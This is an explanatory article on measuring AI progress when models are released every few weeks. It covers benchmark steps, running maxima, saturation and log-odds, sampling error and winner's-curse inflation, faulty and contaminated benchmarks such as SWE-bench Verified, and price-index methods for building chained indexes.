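# Measuring AI progress when new models arrive every few weeks

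## Why frequent releases make progress look different

Researchers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain a few hundred science questions and use the share of correct answers as the score. The most capable models available at a given date form the frontier. When a company releases a new model, people compare it with an older one, and the measured gain is called a step. Pace is the frontier's measured gain per unit of time on a stated scale, such as points per year.

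How much a new model appears to improve depends on which older model it is compared with and how long ago that model came out. When AI companies released a major model every two or three years, this caused little confusion, because everyone used the same older model for comparison and the time between releases was always long. Companies now release improved models every few weeks. Most of the improvements between releases are small, and an observer who judges progress by the latest one can badly misjudge the pace.

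### From rare generations to a stream of releases

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led that index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

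Competition explains part of the shift to more frequent releases, and is the main explanation in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. According to Segreto's *The Release Clock*, companies also stopped saving everything for an annual flagship and began to ship smaller updates between the big ones. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists OpenAI's releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. (The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.) OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, followed by GPT-5.1 in November, 5.2 in December, 5.3 Codex in February 2026, 5.4 in March, 5.5 in April and 5.6 in July.

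July 2026 was especially crowded with releases. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI on July 8, GPT-5.6 in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 within the next two days, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on July 16. The top score on Artificial Analysis' own index stayed at 60 points, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 since June 9, though Fable 5's lead shrank from four points to one. Epoch AI has scores for twelve new models from July, and none beat the best model already on sale.

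New models kept arriving through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the start of September. On November 17 Artificial Analysis reported on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and the next day on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. By November 26, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) had ranked Astra, Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It put Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

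### The arithmetic of small steps

If a capability doubles every d months, the step between two models released g months apart is a factor of 2^(g/d). With a doubling time of 4 months, a two-year gap gives a step of 2^(24/4) = 64, while a two-month gap gives a step of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. Twelve of these smaller steps fit into two years, and together they multiply to the same factor of 64.

| Gap between models | Step | Steps in two years | Total gain |
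|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 64-fold | 1 | 64-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 2 | 64-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 4 | 64-fold |
| 2 months | 1.4-fold | 12 | 64-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 24 | 64-fold |

The rows show the same rate of progress and differ only in how it is divided into releases. Dividing the gap between releases by the base-2 logarithm of the step gives the doubling time. A 1.4-fold step after two months and a 64-fold step after two years both give a doubling time of four months.

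On some scales, scores rise by a similar number of points each year. Epoch finds that the ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, it rises about 2.3 points over a typical two-month gap between releases and 28 points over a two-year gap.

Real data also show small gains compounding. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a benchmark of machine-learning coding tasks to estimate the length of task each model can handle, measured in human working time. The ten models it lists run from GPT-4 (June 2023 version) at 24 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 37.7 hours, a 94-fold gain in 32 months. None of the six models listed after o1-preview (September 2024) improved on the one before it by more than a factor of 1.6, and several improved by only 1.2 to 1.4, so any one of those launches would have looked modest on its own.

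A second problem with frequent releases is noise. The error in a model's score is about the same size however recently its predecessor came out. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is about six points wide, from 159.0 to 164.9. A 28-point gain over two years is much larger than that error, but a 2.3-point gain over two months is within it, so a single release is often not enough to tell whether the frontier moved.

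The gains between releases are also uneven. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 5.0 ECI points higher. Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after that and gained 0.9. Extrapolating from the first gain would have given a forecast about five times the second. The formula describes an average over many releases and is a poor forecast of any single one.

### What to compare a new model with

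People can compare a new model with at least four different things, and each comparison answers a different question. GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on the ECI, is a convenient example because the index also has scores for all the other candidates.

| Compared with | Model | ECI | GPT-5's step | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor | o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | +2.9 | Should a user of the company's old model switch? |
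| The best rival | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 146.9 | +3.1 | Which company is ahead today? |
| The last whole version number | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | +23.8 | How much has changed since the last famous name? |
| The frontier a year earlier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | +20.0 | How fast is the whole field moving? |

In their announcements, companies tend to compare a new model with its predecessor. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it reported more than double its predecessor's score on one science benchmark, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI &amp; Google*. This comparison is useful to subscribers, but it can be ambiguous. GPT-5, for example, was a system of several models, and a rough mapping posted with Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* pairs its fast model with GPT-4o, its reasoning model with o3 and its Pro version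 with o3-pro. Someone who moved to GPT-5's reasoning mode from GPT-4o (129.4 in its November 2024 version) gained about 21 points, while someone who moved to it from o3 gained 3.

The comparison with the best rival matters to buyers and to anyone who follows the race between companies. But it is almost useless for measuring the pace of progress, because with so many competitors the best rival is rarely more than a few months old. GPT-5 could have been far better than every model from 2024 and still have beaten Grok 4 by only three points.

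Companies choose their own version numbers, but the public treats whole numbers as milestones. In early September 2026, TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* described Gemini users who had begun to doubt that a Gemini 4 Pro would ever appear, although Google had released new versions of its smaller Flash models all summer. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3. With the same models, the whole-number step would then have been 20.9 ECI points after 25 months, and the model now called GPT-5 would have been a decimal update that added 2.9 points.

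The frontier a year earlier is the best of the four choices for measuring pace, because the gap is always twelve months, however many models companies release in that time. Epoch AI made this kind of comparison in 2025 on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) answered 47% correctly, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 49%, and Grok 4 (July 2025) 87%. GPT-5 answered 86% in August 2025, which was one point below Grok 4 a month earlier but about 40 points above the frontier roughly a year earlier.

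### The running maximum

Comparing the frontier with a year earlier requires a rule for what counted as the frontier on the earlier date. The usual rule is the running maximum, the best score that any model released by a given date has reached. Plotted over time, it forms a staircase that rises when a new model sets a record and otherwise stays flat.

ECI scores from August to December 2025 show how a running maximum works. GPT-5 set the maximum at 150.0 in August, and GPT-5 Pro raised it to 150.3 in October. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 on November 13, so the maximum did not change. Five days later, Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on November 24, which also left the maximum unchanged, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 155.1 on December 11. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were major launches for their companies, but neither affected the measured pace of progress. Poleg, in *The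 Task Horizon*, plots the same kind of maximum for the length of software tasks that 26 models can complete.

In a running maximum, the pace of progress depends on both the size of the steps and the time between them. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), the best non-reasoning models gained 11.4 ECI points in nine steps, or 1.3 points a step. From o1-mini (September 2024) to Fable 5 (June 2026), the best reasoning models gained 25.8 points in twelve steps, or 2.2 points a step, though o1 alone added six. By Epoch's fitted trends, the pace was more than twice as fast for reasoning models (14 points a year against 6), because their steps were somewhat larger and came closer together (every 53 days on average, against every 80).

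One weakness of the method is that it counts any increase, however small, as a new record. Epoch notes that some changes of leader fall within the margin of error, and if only clear differences counted, several leads would last somewhat longer. Taking the maximum also favors models whose scores happened to come out a little too high, which biases the line upward by an unknown but probably small amount. And the records can change afterwards, because Epoch refits the index as new results arrive. In its data through June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, so GPT-5.5 Pro led. Neither model changed, but in the data Epoch used on September 1 their scores were 161.7 and 162.5, which made Fable 5 the leader from June 9 onwards.

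### Effort and price

Most recent models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much computing the model does before it answers. Higher settings usually score better and cost more. If an old model is tested at a medium setting and a new one at its highest, the difference in their scores reflects both the improvement in the model and the extra computing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks apart in spring 2026, each in a standard version and a Pro version that uses more computing on each question.

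| From | To | ECI step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (156.5) | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (156.5) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | +5.2 |

The same release can therefore look like no progress or like a third of a year's progress. The first two rows are the reliable ones because they hold the version constant. The setting labels have also changed. Epoch's records list GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at "high" and GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 at "xhigh", and Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.6 at "max". A chart that uses each model's best setting is still legitimate, but its caption should mention that it measures what the best available system can do at any cost.

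Price belongs next to the score because progress can lower the price of a given score even when the top score doesn't rise. In July 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis index did not rise for eight days. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point below Fable 5, cost $1.04 per task on the index, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the 51 points of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and cost $0.21 per task, compared with $0.32. At a roughly constant score, the price per task therefore fell quickly during those eight days.

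### GPT-5 over two years and over two months

GPT-5 disappointed many people at its launch, and some commentators took it as evidence that progress had slowed. Measured progress depends heavily on how far back one looks.

Epoch AI compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. It could not use the same tests for both, because later models scored close to the maximum on the tests where GPT-3 had a meaningful score. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Obsolete reports 44% for GPT-3 and 86% for GPT-4, which left GPT-5 room to gain only a few more points. So for each comparison, Epoch chose benchmarks that were widely cited in the field at the time and on which the older model did badly, and it measured the gain in percentage points. It found large improvements both times. Epoch itself calls this approach naive, and the result is fairly weak evidence that the two leaps were equal,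 because a test on which the older model did badly always leaves room for a large gain.

The baseline also needs care, because Epoch could not get results for the original March 2023 GPT-4 on three of the tests. It used the June 2023 update, GPT-4-0613, for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for a set of competition mathematics problems (Mock AIME). Epoch describes the resulting gains as a loose lower bound on the true ones, which holds if the later versions were at least as good as the original. This looks right for GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 127.6 on the ECI against 126.2 for the March 2023 model, but the June 2023 update scores only 121.9. The intervals for the March and June versions overlap, so the June version may not have been worse, but the gains on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 could be slightly too large.

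The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, covers all three generations. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. Epoch reports that the time horizon at a 50% success rate grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete gives the rounded figures as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It describes this as a relative slowdown, but notes that GPT-5 followed GPT-4 five months sooner than GPT-4 followed GPT-3.

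A factor of 36 in 34 months is a doubling every 6.6 months, and a factor of 25 in 29 months is a doubling every 6.2 months. The 25-fold improvement was smaller, but it took five months less, so its pace was, if anything, slightly higher. The difference between 6.2 and 6.6 months is too small to be meaningful, and Epoch concludes that both improvements fit the long-run trend.

(These factors hold only within one version of the measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a larger set of tasks, in use since then, and a correction in March 2026 to an error in the calculation. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* now lists the model at three hours 23 minutes. Dividing that by the old five minutes for GPT-4 would give 41, a number that mixes two scales.)

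Next to models that were a few months old, GPT-5 looks quite different:

| Measure | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 147 | 145 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| METR time horizon | 3 h 23 min | 1 h 50 min | 39 min |

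GPT-5 led on the index by a few points, roughly tied on science questions and lost to Grok 4 on the puzzles. Wildeford's *GPT-5* and Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* made much the same observations that week. Transformer also quoted METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as calling the model "somewhat above-trend". Both descriptions are accurate, because a model can be barely better than its rivals and still be on or above the trend if the rivals are on the trend too.

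Results since GPT-5 support the long view. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models in Epoch's data at its release and now ranks 71st of 242. The best score on the index is now 173, which is 23 points above GPT-5. The frontier gained those 23 points in less than 16 months, after taking 29 months to gain the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no model released in between felt like GPT-4 did.

### Two claims about frequent releases

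People who follow AI disagree about what frequent releases show, and one view is that small steps hide progress. Interconnects argued in August 2025 that progress on benchmarks "has felt slowed for a while" because releases are so frequent and each step is smaller. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* warns that the public and policymakers may stop paying attention because ordinary users cannot see the improvements first-hand. Twelve unremarkable launches can still add up to a 64-fold gain.

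The opposite claim is that constant launches exaggerate progress. Each launch comes with an announcement, usually of a record on some benchmark, and companies can launch more often without progress speeding up. If Segreto is right that the gaps shrank partly because companies made a one-time switch to smaller, more frequent releases, then part of the apparent acceleration came from the release schedule. July 2026 had an extraordinary number of launches, but the highest score to date on both indexes did not rise.

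If small steps hide progress, people's estimates of its pace should fall below the measured pace, and the gap should widen as releases become more frequent. If launches exaggerate progress, the estimates should rise with the number of launches, even in months when the frontier did not advance. Both could be true of different people, depending on whether they follow progress through benchmark tables, which show the small steps, or through headlines about launches.

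## When a benchmark can no longer separate models

A running maximum cannot rise above the benchmark's highest possible score. Once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores bunch together near the top, and even a much better model gains only a point or two. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart. Frequent releases make saturation harder to spot, because a series of small improvements between models looks much the same on a chart as scores held down by the benchmark's limit.

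### The S-shaped curve

A model that is hopeless at a test scores 0%, and so does a model that is even worse. The same happens at the top, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains, so a benchmark can compare models only while they are somewhere in the middle. The usual way to describe this is an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the version behind the ECI:

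expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Take a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 1, and seven models whose capability rises in equal steps from 0 to 6:

| Capability | Score | Gain over the previous model | Log-odds |
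|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | | −1 |
| 1 | 50% | 23 points | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 23 points | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 points | 2 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 points | 3 |
| 5 | 98% | 3 points | 4 |
| 6 | 99% | 1 point | 5 |

Each model is exactly one unit more capable than the one before, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped by the end. Progress is also hard to see at the bottom of the same test's curve, where a step from capability −4 to −3 would raise the score only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

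The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. A score climbs from 10% to 90% over 4.4/a units of capability, where a is the slope. If the frontier gains two units a year, a test with slope 1 covers about 2.2 years of progress, and a test with slope 2 covers about 1.1. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff between sensitivity and range. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive over a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, the range is wider, but few questions fall at any one level, so the results are noisy unless the designers write many more questions.

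### Undoing the curve with log-odds

The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and their logarithm (the log-odds) has no ceiling. A model that scores 95.3% succeeds about 20 times for each failure, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. On the logistic curve, the log-odds equal a(C − D), which is a straight line, so the last column of the table rises by exactly one each time. Near the top, each halving of the failure rate adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.

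This result is partly circular, because the logistic formula produced the scores in the table. Real benchmarks may not follow it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that slower gains near 100% do not prove that progress has slowed, and converting scores to log-odds removes that false impression of a slowdown. But the conversion doesn't show that one unit near the top of a test represents as much progress as one unit in the middle, and units from tests with different slopes aren't comparable.

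Log-odds are also very sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, so a perfect model scores 95%. The models with capabilities 4, 5 and 6 now score about 90.5%, 93.3% and 94.4%. The two one-unit gains in capability appear as log-odds gains of only 0.38 and 0.19, so the errors in the answer key make steady progress look like a slowdown.

Guessing distorts the bottom of the scale in a similar way. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing should score 25%, so *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a curve that starts at the guessing rate instead of zero. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes how it handles both problems by rescaling scores, so that random guessing becomes 0% and, where Epoch AI knows the error rate, the highest achievable score becomes 100%. A raw 40% on the four-option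 test then becomes 20%.

Correcting for a benchmark's errors can change scores a lot. In version 1 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors, so a raw score of 50% on those tiers becomes 88% after correction. Epoch AI released a second version on June 12, 2026, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A chart of FrontierMath log-odds made before the errors were known would have flattened far too early.

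Scores very close to 0% or 100% cause a different problem. Going from 50 to 51 correct answers out of 100 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, so a single lucky answer near the ceiling can look like a substantial gain in capability. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) avoids infinite values by moving extreme scores slightly away from the endpoints before converting them, but the result depends on how far they move. A perfect score becomes 5.3 if treated as 99.5% and 6.9 if treated as 99.9%.

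### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks it could have included, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 2 points for a model with a true success rate of 95% on 100 tasks.

The standard error near the ceiling is less than the 5 points for a model at 50%, so scores there may appear more precise. In units of capability, they are much less precise. On the example test, with 100 tasks, the standard error is worth 0.2 units at 50%, 0.5 at 95% and 1.2 at 99%, which is more than a whole step.

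Detecting a step takes more tasks as scores approach 100%. If two models are tested on separate samples of tasks, about 32 tasks each are enough for the expected gap between 50% and 73% to reach the usual 95% confidence threshold. The step from 88% to 95% needs about 110 tasks each, and the step from 98% to 99% needs about 730. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces these numbers, because some of the random variation from task selection affects both. But a benchmark of a few hundred tasks still becomes unable to detect single steps well before its scores reach 100%.

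### Records set by luck

Sampling error biases a running maximum upward. For example, if 20 models all have a true success rate of 95% and each takes a test of 100 tasks, with independent sampling errors, the highest score should be about 98.6%, or about 3.6 points too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The effect grows with the number of models. The best of five such models should score about 97.4%, and the best of 20 about 98.6%. If companies released all 20 over a year, the highest score so far should rise from 95% to 98.6% without any progress. Fields of this size are realistic after a month as crowded as July 2026.

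This inflation distorts the measured pace only when its size changes. If about the same number of close contenders compete each year, each record is too high by a similar amount, and most of the error cancels when one year's record is subtracted from the next. More frequent releases add contenders, so the later record is inflated more than the earlier one, and the measured pace is too high until the number of contenders stops growing.

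The effect on real leaderboards is smaller than in this example, but still large enough to matter. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, using a February 2026 leaderboard of 173 entries. They repeatedly drew random sets of about 270 tasks, ranked the entries on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling that excess to the full test, they concluded that the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders was about 0.9 points too high. Neither leader came first in more than 31% of the draws, and 13 entries belonged to a top group whose members the test could not reliably rank.

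In 2025 the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier records, because the leaderboard had fewer entries then and scores were probably less inflated. Even so, luck could have produced many of the reported gains.

Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The estimated inflation for the full benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.9 points, and the two largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The method covers only luck in the choice of tasks, so luck in a model's answers from one run to the next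 would add to the inflation.

### Two definitions of saturation

Researchers disagree about when a benchmark counts as saturated. The simplest rule is a fixed score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) applies this rule to 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, counting a benchmark as saturated if any model had reached 80%. By that rule, 27 were saturated. The other 25 included 15 from 2025 and eight from 2024. The remaining two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older tests of video understanding.

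Models had passed at most 73% of the benchmarks released before 2025, according to Deveci and Ataman's own counts, although they conclude that models had passed nearly all of them. Fifteen of the unsaturated benchmarks dated from 2025, which leaves at most 37 older ones, and models still scored below 80% on ten of those. Even so, companies adopt new tests, reach high scores, and then report those tests less often or drop them.

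*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models have been able to reach. If the top models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again.

The saturation index measures how close the top scores on a benchmark are. It is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation in the study.

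The index depends heavily on one choice in its formula, which uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 500 tasks is therefore given the standard error of a test with 22. The top five entries in Xu and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified snapshot run from 79.2% to 76.8%, which gives an index of 0.96, or very high saturation. With the real number of tasks, the index is 0.43, or moderate. In the authors' own test of this choice, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the headline claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

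The index also does not account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark with five models tied at 20% would count as fully saturated. In practice it measures stagnation, which the paper acknowledges is hard to tell apart from saturation.

In a joint analysis of many properties, a benchmark's age and number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those released in the past two years to 55% among those more than five years old, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more tasks had lower saturation, partly because the formula depends on the standard error, which shrinks as tasks are added. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support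 a conclusion.

The two definitions can give opposite answers about the same test. On the example curve, a model at 80% is still on the steep part, and the next equal step would take it to 92%. A benchmark that has just crossed Deveci and Ataman's threshold may therefore still be able to separate stronger models. Conversely, no model could legitimately have scored above 57% on the lower tiers of FrontierMath's first version, so an 80% rule would never have counted them as saturated. A fixed score is easy to apply and gives early warning, but the definition based on separating models is better for deciding whether a gain is real, provided that the standard errors are realistic.

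### Leaked, faulty and overused tests

A benchmark can also stop being informative while its scores still have room to rise. Test questions may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The tasks may be faulty. Companies may tune their models to a familiar test, which raises the score more than the skill it is meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues think this repeated tuning explains why older benchmarks are more saturated, though their data show only that age and saturation are correlated.

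SWE-bench Verified had at least two of these problems. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500 that seemed fair. Companies then reported scores on it with most major launches.

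OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

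The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it covered. The most common was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so many correct solutions failed. Other tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

About 82 of the benchmark's tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the leaders at 80.9% would have had less than three points left to gain. Measured progress would also be faster. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds, but 1.25 after rescaling to a maximum of 83.6%.

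Contamination makes that correction unreliable. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used knowledge of the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only its ID. Some models could therefore pass faulty tasks from memory, and nobody knows how many points that added.

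OpenAI had a stake in judging the benchmark, since entries built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shared the lead on the leaderboard that month. But it included its own model in the contamination test and published examples that others can check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", after an earlier estimate that 5–10% of its tasks had errors. Scores also depend on the software through which models work on the tasks. When Epoch upgraded that software in February 2026, scores improved significantly, so it now shows only results from the new version by default.

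OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a gain of 57 points, compared with six on the old benchmark over a partly overlapping period. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. It withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

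The top score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80%, so its broken tasks did not cap scores at 70%. Some tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed, which raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them. To correct a score, an analyst therefore needs to know the direction of the errors as well as the error rate.

### When to retire a test

The most direct check is to compare the gap between the top models with its standard error, using the same tasks for every model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) adds a comparison with a harder test, and suggests replacing the old test when the spread among its top five models is less than a fifth of their spread on the harder one. The top five models on SWE-bench had a spread of 1.3 points there and 9.1 on GPQA, a ratio of 0.14. That result overstates the problem, because choosing the models with the best SWE-bench scores guarantees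 that those scores will be close together. Choosing the models by a third measure would be fairer.

A test that can no longer rank this month's models can still measure the pace of progress. If the top five are within two points of each other but 20 points above the best model of a year earlier, the test still shows a clear yearly gain, although scores close to the ceiling understate it. The test stops being useful for measuring pace once the best model of a year earlier also scored close to the ceiling.

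Before concluding that models have stalled, someone should read the tasks that the best models still fail. OpenAI found most of the faults that mattered in SWE-bench Verified by auditing about a quarter of it, because faulty tasks are concentrated among the failures. Someone should also read the successes, which is where weak tests and memorized answers show up, starting with any supposedly impossible task that a model solved.

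Missing scores are weaker evidence that a benchmark can no longer separate models, because a company may leave a test out for reasons of cost or marketing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without reported results on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. These tests can still be informative about weaker models, so it makes sense to retire them only for frontier models.

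Models' answers can also help separate them when their scores no longer do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had an AI judge compare pairs of models using only their correct solutions to easy tasks, and used the comparisons to predict how well the models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline using only the saturated scores. However, hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions much worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method is least reliable when a new kind of model arrives, which is when people most need it.

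A replacement benchmark should be hard enough to leave room for improvement. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider a test useless from the start if the best model already scores 80%, and recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. The bottom of that range is too low for most tests. With 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually solve none, and so will a model with twice that rate. A starting score of 5–10% on several hundred tasks leaves almost as much room for improvement and allows comparisons as soon as the test is released. Evaluators should also score several models on both tests before dropping the old one, because the two sets of results can't be linked without that overlap.

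## Fixed-base and chained indexes

No single test has lasted long enough to measure AI progress from 2020 to 2026. Anyone who wants a long series has to combine several tests into an index and replace them as they stop being useful. Statistical agencies have worked on the same problem in price indexes for more than a century, because shops constantly drop old goods and stock new ones.

A fixed-base index keeps one list of goods and one set of weights, and compares every month with the same base month. A chained index measures the change from each month to the next and multiplies the changes together, so the list and the weights can change at every step.

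The standard reference on the theory is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), a joint publication of six international bodies. The economist Erwin Diewert led the drafting. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) surveys the formulas and the open problems.

### How price statisticians average changes

Suppose a household buys 10 packets of coffee and 10 of tea at $2 each. A year later coffee costs $3 and tea still costs $2, and the household buys 6 packets of coffee and 14 of tea. In the formulas below, p is a price, q a quantity and s a good's share of spending, and 0 and 1 stand for the first and second years.

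| Index | Formula | Price rise in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ | 25.0% |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ | 15.0% |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 19.9% |
| Törnqvist | product of (p₁/p₀)^((s₀+s₁)/2) | 19.8% |
| Carli | average of p₁/p₀ | 25.0% |
| Jevons | geometric mean of p₁/p₀ | 22.5% |

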